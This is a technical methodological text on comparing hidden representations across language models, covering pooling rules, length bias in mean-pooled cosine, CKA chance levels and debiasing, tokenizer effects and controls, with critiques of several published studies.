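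3. Give every text the same kind of ending, such as a full stop, and never cut after a fixed number of tokens. With a fixed prompt ending, try at least two wordings.

4. Avoid first-token pooling in causal models. Use maximum pooling only as an extra check, since it depends on each model's axes.

5. Choose the method before computing any scores. Picking the pooling method, token or template with the highest score raises the chance level in the same way as picking the best pair of layers, so a permutation test would have to repeat that choice in every shuffle.

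No single method is safe enough to report alone, but some pairs are especially informative:

| Report together | What a large difference may mean |
|---|---|
| Mean over shared boundaries, and last state after a full stop | If only the mean scores high, the models may share little beyond the words and topics of the texts. If only the last state does, they may agree mainly on what follows. |
| Last state with the natural ending, and with a fixed prompt ending | The score depends on the final token or on the task that the prompt sets. |
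| Mean over the whole text, and mean over its second half | States that have seen little of the text affect the score. |
| Mean over the prompt, and mean over generated text that both models read | The score depends on what the writing model adds to the prompt. |

The first pair is the most useful default because a researcher can compute both vectors from the same stored states without extra runs.

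## Text length and token count

The average of a text's hidden states depends on how many there are. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to single tokens and keeps what all the states share, so the averages of two long texts can look similar even if the texts are unrelated. The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, so with the same limit of 512 tokens, one model can process more than twice as much Hebrew as another.

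### Why long texts look similar

In *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, Mitra and Kumar derive how the cosine between two averages changes with length. They treat every hidden state as the sum of a vector μ, which all states in the layer share, and random noise with variance σ² in each of the d columns. The noise is independent from token to token. The derivation has three steps:

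1. Averaging m states leaves μ unchanged and divides the noise variance by m, so the squared length of the average is about ‖μ‖² + σ²d/m.
2. For a second text with n tokens, the squared length is about ‖μ‖² + σ²d/n.
3. In thousands of dimensions, the noise in the two averages is nearly perpendicular to μ and to each other, so their dot product is about ‖μ‖².

Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

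expected cosine ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)), where ρ = σ²d / ‖μ‖².

When both texts have n tokens, this is n/(n + ρ).

Mitra and Kumar tested the formula on random vectors with d = 4,096, σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 10, so ρ = 40.96. The expected cosine is then 0.20 for two texts of 10 tokens, 0.71 for two of 100 and 0.96 for two of 1,000. The vectors have no content, so the whole increase comes from averaging.

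The formula is sound, but the paper's interpretation of ρ is reversed: a larger ρ means less anisotropy, not more. The expected cosine between two single tokens is 1/(1 + ρ), so states that share a large common component have a small ρ.

| ρ | Two single tokens | Two texts of 10 | Two texts of 100 | Two texts of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.9998 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
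| 40.96 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The cosine is most sensitive to length when ρ is close to the number of tokens. When ρ is much smaller, the cosine is already near 1, and when ρ is much larger, the noise still dominates after averaging. Doubling the length of both texts raises the cosine by at most about 0.17.

The derivation assumes that μ is much longer than the noise (ρ far below 1). The random vectors violate that assumption because their noise is more than six times as long as μ. When the assumption holds, text length changes the cosine only slightly, but this can still matter if a study compares scores such as 0.97 and 0.98.

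Real tokens from one text also aren't independent. To model this, we can add a component that is constant within a text but differs between texts, and whose squared length is τ times that of μ. Two unrelated texts of n tokens then have an expected cosine of 1/(1 + τ + ρ/n). With τ = 0.25 and ρ = 10, this is 0.74 for 100 tokens and 0.79 for 1,000. The cosine still rises with length, but it now approaches 0.80 instead of 1.

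### Results for code, translations and captions

Mitra and Kumar looked for the effect in real models. For code, they used 164 programming problems from HumanEvalPack, each with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each problem, they calculated a "Python proximity", which is the similarity between Python and another language minus that language's average similarity to the rest. For natural language, they used English sentences with French or German translations.

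They then measured how much of the variation in the scores the length ratio explained (R²). This ratio is the smaller token count divided by the larger, so it is 1 when the lengths are equal.

| Model and data | Items | Python proximity, cosine | Raw cosine | Raw CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 164 | 0.72 | 0.76 | below 0.001 |
| CodeLlama-7B-Python | 164 | 0.75 | 0.79 | below 0.001 |
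| CodeLlama-13B | 164 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 164 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Mistral-7B, English–French | 442 | – | 0.23 | below 0.001 |
| Mistral-7B, English–German | 428 | – | 0.33 | 0.006 |

Two other predictors, the depth of the program's syntax tree and the share of tokens the languages have in common, added almost nothing for code.

Mitra and Kumar also report that, for CodeLlama-7B, the standardised coefficient of the length ratio changed sign between cosine and CKA. It was +0.86 under cosine, so Python looked closer to the other languages when the solutions had similar lengths. Under CKA it was −0.37, and R² fell from 0.72 to 0.13. They conclude that Python's apparent place at the centre of these models comes from the similarity measure.

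Mitra and Kumar's last experiment used CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a common space. They compared 400 artificial captions of different lengths with a single image of random noise. Length explained 21% of the variation when they used the state at the end of the caption, and less than 1% when they averaged over the caption. They attribute the second result to CLIP's low anisotropy, which they say makes ρ small, but low anisotropy would make ρ large. The effect could still disappear if ρ were much larger than the number of tokens in a caption, but the formula is unreliable here because the image and the caption come from different encoders and needn't share μ.

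A high R² doesn't prove that averaging causes the relationship, because differences in length often come with differences in content. A Python solution that calls one library function is shorter than a Java solution that uses an explicit loop, but it's also a different program. Averaging the same number of states from every solution would separate the effect of averaging from the effect of content. Mitra and Kumar recommend equalising lengths in this way, but their reported results come from changing the measure instead.

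### Does short code make Python look central?

Mitra and Kumar's formula implies that Python's short solutions lower its similarity to the other languages and make it look less central, although Mitra and Kumar argue that short solutions inflate the similarity. For example, if a Python solution has 60 tokens and the Java and Go solutions have 100 each, then with ρ = 40.96 and no shared content, the expected cosine is 0.65 between Python and Java and 0.71 between Java and Go.

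The positive coefficient fits this reading. Python's disadvantage shrinks as its solutions approach the length of those in other languages, so its proximity rises with the length ratio. Correcting for length should make Python look more central. It should do the same for English text, which usually takes fewer tokens than its translations.

The random-vector test doesn't show that equal lengths raise similarity either. One text in each pair had 100 tokens and the other had between 100 and 333. The formula gives a cosine of 0.71 when both have 100 tokens and 0.79 when the second has 333, so the cosine falls as the lengths become more equal. It depends on the number of tokens in each text, which the ratio alone doesn't determine.

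Short texts can also gain an advantage from the very large first-token states described earlier. Suppose the first state has 30 times the norm of the others and points in the same direction in every text, while the other states are unrelated. The cosine is then 0.92 between the 60-token Python solution and the Java one, and 0.90 between Java and Go. The second is lower because averaging more tokens dilutes the common part. This effect would give the length ratio a negative coefficient, so it probably wasn't the main one in the four code models.

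A later study supports the view that length differences lower similarity. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) compared 7,735 solutions to competitive programming problems in 11 languages, with average lengths ranging from about 280 characters for Python to 1,700 for Rust. They averaged the states of each solution, averaged the resulting vectors within each language, and took the cosine between the language averages. Pairs of languages with larger length differences had lower cosines in all three models, with absolute correlations of 0.24 to 0.49 depending on the model and layer.

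The relationship was much stronger when Diera and colleagues compared code with English problem descriptions. The absolute correlation between a language's similarity to English and its average length reached 0.88 in CodeLlama-7B and 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, though each correlation covers only 11 languages. The researchers paired each solution with randomly chosen descriptions, so most pairs had no specific content in common. This is close to the case the formula describes, which may be why length predicts the scores so well.

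StarEncoder, the third model, showed little relationship between length and similarity to English, with a maximum of 0.23. It was also the most anisotropic of the three, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.98 between randomly paired solutions. This agrees with the corrected reading of ρ, under which length can have less effect when anisotropy is strong. The evidence is weak, because StarEncoder is also much smaller than the other two models and is an encoder.

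### Why a CKA of 0.9997 need not mean convergence

Mitra and Kumar also use CKA to argue that models represent different languages similarly. Their average CKA was 0.9997 for Mistral-7B on both language pairs. The averages for code varied much more. CodeLlama-7B-Python scored only 0.52 and CodeLlama-7B scored 0.65, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reached 0.91 and CodeLlama-13B reached 0.997.

They computed these scores separately for each pair of texts, using only tokens that appear in both. For the translations, they required at least three shared tokens, so some matrices may have had only three rows. Their printed formula also omits centring. Using so few rows or omitting centring can push CKA towards 1, as explained earlier.

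Three rows are enough to show how large the effect can be. Suppose all states have length 1 and the cosines between the three tokens are as follows:

| Pair of tokens | English text | French text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The closest tokens differ between the texts, but CKA without centring is 0.997. With centring it is 0.50, the lowest average that random pairings of three rows can give.

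Two other details suggest that the code omitted centring, though they don't prove it. Mitra and Kumar write that linear CKA isn't invariant to translation, which is true only without centring. They also report a coefficient of +0.51 for the RV coefficient, compared with −0.37 for CKA. On centred data, the RV coefficient and linear CKA have the same formula, so the two calculations must have treated the data differently, which may explain the change of sign.

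The choice of tokens also limits the result, because the tokens that an English sentence shares with its French translation are mostly punctuation, numbers and names. A high score would therefore be weak evidence of how the model represents the words that were translated. The large gap between CodeLlama-7B and CodeLlama-13B, two sizes of one model, is also easier to explain by a few dominant rows or directions than by a real difference in convergence.

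### Which studies the criticism applies to

Mitra and Kumar name several studies whose conclusions they think depend on mean-pooled cosine. Two of the best known used other methods.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama 2 prompts such as a list of French words with their Chinese translations, leaving out the last translation. They used a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the state at the final prompt token in each layer to get the word the model would predict if it stopped there. In the middle layers, the English translation was more likely than the Chinese one, which became more likely only near the final layer.

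They also measured how closely the same state lines up with the vectors for output tokens. Neither method averages over positions, so the length formula doesn't apply.

Tokenization may still have affected their results in another way. Wendler and colleagues chose Chinese words that are all single tokens in Llama 2, but only 55% of their French words, 43% of their German words and 13% of their Russian words are single tokens. On a task that only required repeating a word, the detour through English was weaker for Chinese. They suggest that the model needs the detour less for a language with its own single tokens.

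In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) used the logit lens on longer generated text and tested whether steering vectors could change what a model writes about. Vectors made from English sentences generally worked better than vectors made from sentences in the output language. They used cosine similarity only in a secondary analysis, where it was about 0.8 between vectors for the same topic in different languages. Each steering vector is a difference between states, which cancels most of the common direction. They list token length as a limitation. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, their English words averaged 1.39 tokens and their German words 2.12.

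The criticism does apply to the mean-pooled cosine similarity in *LinguaMap*. *LinguaMap* describes the measure as robust to differences in tokenization and reports that similarity rises in the early layers, stays high in the middle and falls near the end.

Length alone can't produce this pattern, because a prompt has the same number of tokens in every layer. But the common direction can grow or shrink with depth, which changes ρ and raises or lowers the cosine between any two prompts. In the code models that Diera and colleagues tested, the average cosine between random solutions was at least 0.74 in every layer. A study like *LinguaMap* would therefore need to show, layer by layer, that translations are more similar than unrelated prompts of the same lengths.

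### How length can make two models agree

Cosine similarity can't compare vectors from different models, but text length can still make the models appear to agree. Suppose two models read four texts of 10, 20, 50 and 100 tokens, and all their states are random and unrelated. In either model, the squared distance between the average states of two texts with m and n tokens is then about σ²d(1/m + 1/n).

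| Lengths of the two texts | Squared distance, as a multiple of σ²d |
|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 0.15 |
| 10 and 50 | 0.12 |
| 10 and 100 | 0.11 |
| 20 and 50 | 0.07 |
| 20 and 100 | 0.06 |
| 50 and 100 | 0.03 |

Neither model represents the texts in any meaningful way, but both rank the six distances in the same order, so RSA with Spearman correlation is 1. Neighbour overlap with k = 1 is also 1, because in both models the 100-token text is the nearest neighbour of the other three, and the 50-token text is nearest to it.

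The effect will usually be smaller with real states because they carry information about the text. It matters most when the texts are short and vary widely in length, as in a set that mixes headlines with paragraphs.

A free permutation test wouldn't reveal the problem, but the shuffle within length bands described earlier would. Debiased CKA is much less affected, because it measures whether the two models' states vary together rather than just whether the same texts lie far from the rest. With enough texts, it would be close to 0 here.

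### The same token limit covers different amounts of text

How much text a fixed token limit covers depends on the tokenizer. Li, Zhang and Zong (2025), in *TokAlign*, measured the average number of bytes per token for five tokenizers. Multiplying their figures by 512 shows how much text a 512-token limit covers:

| Text | Gemma | Llama 3 | Llama 2 | Qwen2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,303 | 2,357 | 1,979 | 2,298 | 2,279 |
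| Python code | 1,710 | 2,116 | 1,540 | 2,065 | 1,655 |
| Chinese | 1,914 | 1,657 | 944 | 2,041 | 1,019 |
| Hebrew | 2,073 | 952 | 915 | 2,241 | 1,043 |
| Armenian | 1,645 | 597 | 870 | 949 | 713 |

In English, Llama 3 processes about 60 bytes (roughly ten words) more text than Qwen2. This hardly affects an average over the whole text, but it can invalidate a comparison of last-token states because the two models stop at different words. In Hebrew, Qwen2 processes more than twice as much text as Llama 3, so even the averages cover different texts.

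Newer tokenizers still differ in characters per token. Roberts and colleagues compared ten, including those of Claude 4.5, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5, Llama 4 and Qwen3, on eight kinds of text, with 50 samples of each kind and at least 1,000 characters per sample. The highest and lowest rates differed by about 20% to 50% for most kinds of text, and by 100% for numbers and emojis. Essays had about 25% more characters per token than technical papers.

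The usual rule that a token is about three-quarters of a word is too rough to correct for this. Among the 10,000 most common English words, the average was closer to 0.6 words per token for the DeepSeek and Mistral tokenizers, while Claude's and Gemini's stayed well above 0.75 for the first 5,000. For words drawn at random from a dictionary, the average was only 0.35 to 0.45.

Bytes per token can vary much more between texts than between tokenizers. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports medians of 4.07 and 4.21 bytes per token for the Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 tokenizers on 500 old books, and 4.24 and 4.46 on 500 scientific documents. Within a sample of these documents, the rate ranged from about 2.4 to 5.5. A passage of 4,096 bytes was about 1,000 tokens in one book and 1,600 in another, so a fixed token limit gives even a single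 model very different amounts of text.

### Setting the context in bytes

Lufkin and colleagues avoided token limits by measuring all context in bytes. They wanted to know how much earlier text helps a model predict what comes next, and they compared two Qwen3.5 models with two Llama 3.1 models. Their method works as follows:

1. Tokenize the whole document with each tokenizer and record the byte at which every token begins.
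2. Find the common token starts, which are the bytes where a token begins under all the tokenizers.
3. Choose a target position, for example halfway through the document, and move it to the nearest common token start that also begins a sentence.
4. Choose a context length in bytes, count back that far from the target, and start each model's input at its nearest token.
5. Give the model only this stretch, with nothing before it and no stored states from a longer run.

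For contexts of 4,096 bytes or longer, the actual length differed from the intended length by at most 36 bytes, or less than 1%. The full document is tokenized before the context is cut, so cutting doesn't change how the remaining text splits into tokens.

The study measured predictions, but the same method works for hidden states. A common token start is also a shared boundary, so the states just before the target form a matched row. For an exact match, the input in step 4 should also begin at a common token start, so that both models read the same bytes. Otherwise, one model may begin a few bytes earlier than the other.

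Lufkin and colleagues also found that doubling the context improved prediction at every length they tested, but each doubling helped about a fifth less than the one before. This suggests that losing some distant text matters less than losing the most recent words. If a researcher must limit the number of tokens and wants the last state, it's better to drop the beginning of the text, so that both models still stop at the same place.

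Equal byte counts don't give equal token counts. At the median rates for books, 4,096 bytes is about 1,006 tokens under one tokenizer and 973 under the other. That difference barely changes an average, but a Hebrew passage of the same length would be about 2,200 tokens for Llama 3 and 940 for Qwen2. Averaging only over shared boundaries avoids this problem too.

### Removing the effect of length

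Diera and colleagues made solution lengths more similar across languages by keeping only solutions of 200 to 800 characters. This reduced the ratio between the longest and shortest average lengths from about six to 1.61 and left at least 146 solutions per language. A wider range would have kept more solutions but brought back some of the length differences.

However, matching can change the content. Most Rust solutions under 800 characters probably solve simpler problems, so the languages may no longer cover the same tasks. Another option is to keep every text and average the same number of states from each, for example those at 50 randomly chosen shared boundaries. Repeating the random choice shows how much the score depends on it.

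**Subtracting the mean state** from the texts' vectors removes their common direction, so unrelated texts have an expected cosine of about 0, whatever their length. Diera and colleagues combined this step with length matching and found groups of related programming languages but no single centre. High-level scripting languages were closest to English.

Subtracting the mean isn't enough to remove the effect of length when the texts share content. If two translations share a component t, then t replaces μ in the formula, and ρ becomes σ²d/‖t‖². Longer translations will still look more similar than shorter ones. In the example with four random texts, subtracting the mean wouldn't help RSA, because it leaves Euclidean distances unchanged.

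**Researchers can regress the scores on length.** Based on the formula, 1/m + 1/n seems a better predictor for cosine than the ratio of the lengths, which is the same for two texts of 10 tokens as for two of 1,000. For RSA, they can calculate 1/m + 1/n for every pair of texts using each model's own token counts, remove its effect from that model's distances, and correlate what remains for the two models.

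Like the correction for similar inputs, regression can remove real agreement, for example if the long texts are court rulings and the short ones are recipes. Reporting the score before and after the regression gives a range, and a large gap means the texts need better matching.

**Unrelated texts of the same lengths can serve as a control.** A translation study can pair each English sentence with the French translation of a different sentence, matched in token count to the correct translation. If correct pairs score 0.93 and mismatched pairs score 0.91, only 0.02 of the similarity depends on the particular sentence's meaning. This control needs no formula and also accounts for the common direction in each layer.

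## Running and judging a complete comparison

Following one score through every decision, from choosing the texts to writing the final report, helps show which decisions can make similarity appear or disappear.

### An invented comparison

Model A has width 4,096, model B has width 3,584, and they use different tokenizers. Before computing anything, the researcher writes down the claim that the two models' middle layers distinguish between texts on the same subject in similar ways. The scores in this example are made up but consistent with the formulas for chance CKA.

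The broad text set has 2,000 web passages, 100 on each of 20 subjects. The narrow set has 2,000 reports of court cases. Every passage ends in a full stop, and both models read it whole. In each passage, the researcher finds the shared boundaries, leaves out the first token and any position with a massive activation, and keeps 30 that are spread evenly through the text. Each set then gives 60,000 token rows, or 2,000 rows after averaging the 30 states of each passage. The researcher decides in advance to use the layer halfway through each model.

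If the states varied equally in every direction, chance CKA would be about 0.06 for the 60,000 token rows and 0.66 for the 2,000 averages. Averaging the states could therefore make two unrelated models look similar.

Real states vary mostly in fewer directions. The example assumes an effective dimension of 1,000 in both models, which is high but makes the corrections easy to see. These are the scores on the broad set:

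| Rows | Ordinary CKA | Ordinary, whole texts shuffled | Debiased CKA | Debiased, whole texts shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 token rows | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 2,000 averages | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Averaging raises ordinary CKA from 0.31 to 0.53 but leaves debiased CKA unchanged, so the whole increase comes from having fewer rows. The 0.53 is far above the 0.33 obtained by shuffling but below the 0.66 predicted from the full widths, so a researcher who relied on the widths alone would have dismissed a real similarity.

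When both models have the same effective dimension, ordinary CKA is roughly c + (1 − c) × debiased CKA, where c is the chance level. For the averages, this is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.30 = 0.53.

The shuffled token rows stay above 0 after debiasing because the example assumes that 40% of each state's variance is shared across its passage. Calibrating against the whole-text shuffles lowers the token score from 0.30 to about 0.25.

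*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the bias in real models. It compared the base and chat versions of seven models on 200 TruthfulQA questions, using the last token's state at layer 18. Debiasing lowered the average CKA between different models from 0.718 to 0.646, and between two versions of the same model from 0.843 to 0.801. Both drops imply a chance level of about 0.2, which corresponds to an effective dimension of about 50. Random matrices with 200 rows and 8,192 columns had a CKA of 0.976 before debiasing and 0.001 after, so a test on random data can greatly overstate the bias in real states.

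The next step is to compare two pooling rules on both text sets, using debiased CKA:

| Texts | Average of 30 states | State at the final full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Broad set | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Broad set, each subject's average subtracted | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Court reports | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The claim is about differences within a subject, so only the last two lines test it. Their scores are low, but shuffling passages within their subject gives even lower scores, below 0.01. The models therefore agree slightly on these differences.

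At layer 0, the averages score 0.06 on the court reports, so shared words could account for much of the 0.08. The 0.09 at the final full stop is better evidence, because the full stop's embedding is the same in every passage.

The last step is to check how much passage length affects the scores, since the broad passages run from 60 to 600 tokens. Averaging the states of all the tokens in each passage gives an RSA of 0.46, and shuffling passages only among others of similar length still gives 0.21. Using 30 states from every passage lowers these scores to 0.27 and 0.01, so length contributed much of the first RSA score. Debiased CKA hardly changes, at 0.31 with all the tokens and 0.30 with 30 states.

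The claim has weak support, because the scores on the court reports are only 0.08 and 0.09, compared with about 0 by chance. A paper that gave only the ordinary CKA of the averaged web passages would report 0.53 for the same two models.

### Diagnosing a suspicious pattern

Most surprising scores have at least two possible causes, and a cheap test can usually separate them.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Test |
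|---|---|---|
| High score at layer 0 | Rows with the same token group together in both models, or the embeddings themselves are alike | Keep one row per distinct token. If debiased CKA falls to about 0, repeated tokens caused the score. |
| Score vanishes under debiasing | The models share nothing, or too little to detect with so few rows | Add texts. A weak similarity will settle above the shuffled scores. |
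| Agreement only with mean pooling | Shared words and subjects, text length, or last states that depend on the ending | Score the averages at layer 0 and shuffle within length bands. Repeat the last-state score with a fixed ending. |
| Agreement only on mixed topics | The models share only the topics, or the narrow texts differ too little to give stable states | Subtract topic averages from the mixed set. On the narrow set, compare each model with itself, using different positions from the same texts. |
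| Low score that rises once outlier states are removed | One model has a few very long rows, the two models have them at different items, or the rows are misaligned | List the longest rows in each model with their byte positions, and compare neighbour overlap before and after the removal. |
| High score that falls once outlier states are removed | Both models have very long rows at the same items | Shuffle rows only among rows at the same token position. |

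Outliers can hide similarity between models. When one direction carries nearly all the variance, CKA depends almost entirely on whether the same items stand out in both models. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* trained the same image classifier from different random starts. Images with blue backgrounds dominated many layers of one network, and images with white backgrounds dominated many layers of another, so the layers looked alike within each network but different between the two. Leaving out the 10% most dominant images removed the blocks of similar layers in all three training runs examined, and leaving out 1% was enough in one of them.

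Removing outliers gives the researcher another way to tune the result. It's best to fix the cutoff before computing any scores, remove each affected row from both models, and report how many rows were removed. If the score keeps changing as the cutoff moves, no single score describes the comparison well.

### Controls

Running model A through the code twice, as if it were two models, should give a CKA of 1. A lower score points to an error, such as texts in a different order. A stricter test splits each passage's 30 boundaries into odd and even ones, averages the model's vectors over each half, and compares the two sets of averages. If this gives 0.88 on the broad set and 0.55 on the court reports, the averages for the court reports depend heavily on which positions the researcher chose, which probably lowers the score between A and B too.

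Two versions of one model are a less reliable reference. In data from Tang and colleagues, the base version of Qwen3 1.7B had a debiased CKA of 0.674 with its chat version and 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5 7B. Tang and colleagues count the second pair as unrelated because neither model derives from the other, but the two share a developer and a tokenizer.

To isolate the tokenizer's effect, *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) gives one model the same string split in three ways: the usual way, at random, and into single characters.

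Drawing evenly from all possible splits is harsher than switching to another real tokenizer. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* shows that, with an unlimited vocabulary, this method cuts between any two letters with probability one half, so "unbelievable" would get five or six cuts on average. The same paper describes a method that draws evenly among splits with a chosen number of extra cuts. If copying model B's exact cuts isn't possible, a researcher can set that number to match how often B's tokenizer cuts where A's doesn't.

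**Untrained models.** *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) randomises models in two useful ways. One replaces every weight with noise that has the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The other keeps the trained embeddings and randomises the rest. Comparing the two shows how much of a score comes from trained embeddings passing through random layers.

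Tang and colleagues randomised all the weights in their seven models. Average debiased CKA was 0.46, compared with 0.69 for the trained models. Training clearly increased similarity, but the random models already scored far above 0. Having only 200 rows doesn't explain this, because debiasing removes that effect. Even random layers tend to give similar states to texts with similar words, so 0.46 is a better baseline than 0 for judging what training added.

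The control can also reveal a problem with the measure. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* compared Qwen2 0.5B with the encoder of FLAN-T5 at middle layers:

| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

The paper attributes the reversal in CKA to a few very large dimensions in the trained models. The small number of rows probably contributed too. The test used 24 pairs of concepts, which give at most 48 rows, and with 48 rows, unrelated states with an effective dimension of 200 would score about 0.81 by chance. Neighbour overlap, which is much less affected by either problem, was three to six times as high for the trained models.

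**Shuffled pairs.** *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared five models of about 1 billion parameters that different groups had trained, one each for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. Each row paired a sentence in one language with its translation in the other. Average CKA in the last layer was 0.71 with correct translations and 0.18 with shuffled ones, and correct translations scored higher for all ten pairs of models. Because each model processed a different language, shared words can explain much less of the result than in a comparison on English text, although names and numbers may still match.

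### Reporting many settings

Two text sets, two pooling rules, three depths and two measures give 24 scores. If a paper reports only the highest, readers can't tell whether the finding depends on one lucky combination.

Social scientists have the same problem when an analysis involves many reasonable choices, and one answer is multiverse analysis. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes it in four steps: list the decisions that could vary, find legitimate alternatives for each, remove the combinations that are implausible or invalid, and run every analysis that remains.

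The third step matters a lot for similarity scores. Pairing tokens by position number is an error, and so is cutting texts after a fixed number of tokens when using last states. Including such settings would widen the range of scores without adding any information about the models.

A specification curve then presents the results, showing the estimates in order with the choices behind each one (*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, 2026). CKA and neighbour overlap need separate curves because their scales differ. If every broad-set score is above every narrow-set score, readers can see that the choice of texts matters more than the pooling rule.

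The researcher should also mark the setting chosen before the first results came in. For the invented claim, that setting compares middle-layer states at the final full stop on the court reports, using debiased CKA. The other settings show how much the answer depends on those choices, but 20 positive scores from the same texts and models shouldn't be counted as 20 independent findings.

To test a whole grid of settings, the researcher can shuffle the texts once, apply that order to every setting that uses them, and record the median score. Repeating this 200 times shows what medians to expect by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same approach for the choice of layers.

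Even with a correct shuffle, calibrating the highest score over all layers can understate strong agreement between one pair of layers if another pair has a high chance level. Suppose one pair scores 0.50 with a chance level of 0.02, and another scores 0.45 with a chance level of 0.40. The highest real score is 0.50 and the highest shuffled score is about 0.40, so the calibrated maximum is 0.17. Calibrating the first pair by itself gives 0.49.

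*From Plato to Aristotle* found that calibrating the maximum CKA over layers can reverse a conclusion. For the LLaMA-1 models, it changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. At the middle and final layers, the calibrated trend kept its sign. This weakens Gröger and colleagues' case that the rise in CKA with capability is mostly an artifact, and the question seems open. A study should therefore report scores at fixed depths alongside any maximum. Debiased CKA also helps because its chance level is near 0 at every layer.

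### High scores in a study of linear alignment

*Ventriloquist LLMs*, a 2026 study by Matt Gorbett and Suman Jana, asks whether a linear map can connect one model's final states to another model's output. It first reports CKA scores of 0.595 to 0.881 between five models built to produce text embeddings. Many pairs of chat models also score above 0.5, with these settings:

| Decision | In the study | Consequence |
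|---|---|---|
| Texts | Instructions from Alpaca and questions from TriviaQA | Differences in subject or task may dominate |
| States | Final layer, averaged over the tokens | Text length and early tokens affect the average |
| Rows | 2,000 test texts, repeated with three random samples | Chance CKA may be well above 0 |
| Bias correction | Centring, but no debiasing | The chance level is unknown |
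| Shuffling | For SVCCA only | The CKA scores have no matching control |
| Tokenizers | Not needed for CKA, since each row is a whole text | Tokenizer match enters only in the later tests |

Two of the models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, have the same widths as the invented pair, so the isotropic chance level is again 0.66. With an effective dimension of 50, it would be 0.02. The bias is probably closer to the lower figure, but averaged final states may be more spread out than the last-token states that Tang and colleagues used. Shuffling the rows, as the study already does for SVCCA, would show how large the bias is.

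*Ventriloquist LLMs* treats CKA scores above 0.5 as meaningful shared structure, but that threshold has little basis. Tang and colleagues found debiased scores of 0.61 to 0.80 between every pair of their seven trained models, and an average of 0.46 between untrained ones. The scores in *Ventriloquist LLMs* suggest that the models arrange a varied set of questions and instructions in partly similar ways, but they don't separate similarity due to meaning from similarity due to subject, length or shared words.

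The functional tests measure something different from CKA because they use a linear map, which can stretch directions that CKA leaves at their original size. In the first test, a classifier trained on one model's embeddings received embeddings mapped from another model. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 5.8 percentage points on four datasets covering sentiment, question type and topic. Both models therefore contain the information needed for these labels in linearly related forms.

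MNLI is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The loss from mapping is unclear on this task because the appendix gives the OpenAI classifier's own accuracy as 87.9% in one row and 59.1% in another.

Fitting the map on unrelated text from Wikipedia and film reviews lowered accuracy much more. On DBpedia, which has 14 topics, accuracy fell from about 99% to between 54% and 80%. The paper concludes that the map is largely independent of the task. Accuracy was far above guessing, but the drop suggests that the texts used to fit a map matter a great deal.

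In the next test, the researchers fed one chat model's mapped states into another's output layer and asked 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Qwen2.5 7B answered 70% correctly by itself and 68% through the output layer of Llama 3 8B, which answered 58% correctly by itself. Qwen also reached 68% through the output layer of the smallest Gemma 3 model, which answered only 22% correctly by itself. The map preserved Qwen's choice among the four answer letters. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

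Generating whole answers is a harder test because errors can build up over 128 tokens. Two language models scored the answers, giving the best pairs 3.9 to 4.7 out of 10, compared with 6.5 to 7.1 for the larger models alone. Coherent answers are strong evidence that the final states of some models predict the next token in linearly related ways. Like the steering vectors that Jiralerspong and Bricken transferred, they test what a match between models can do. But the study relates text quality to tokenizers and model size, not to CKA, so it doesn't show that a higher CKA predicts better transfer.

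Across 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, text quality correlated at 0.898 with the tokenizers' exact match rate, the share of tokens that are identical at the same position. There are several reasons to doubt that this correlation shows that alignment requires a high match rate.

The match rate between Qwen3 and Gemma 3 was only 0.23, even though 93% of the windows closed at once in the alignment by Ognev and colleagues, which included both families. Drift could explain some of the gap, and whitespace markers may explain more. All the rates below 0.25 come from pairs in which one tokenizer uses "▁" (Gemma 3 or Mistral 7B) and the other uses "Ġ". If the code compared the stored strings, the correlation mainly separates Gemma and Mistral 7B from the other models, whatever the real reason for their poor results.

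The match rate also can't explain differences between directions. Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5 14B scored 4.13 in one direction and 1.86 in the other, although the match rate was 0.672 in both.

The pairing rule may have made tokenizer differences more harmful. It matches each token in one model with the first token in the other that ends at the same character or later. In "unbelievable results", it pairs "un" with "unbel" and "believ" with "ievable", so the second model has processed more text than the first in two of the four pairs. Keeping only pairs whose tokens end at the same character would remove these two, and refitting the maps without them would show how much they mattered.

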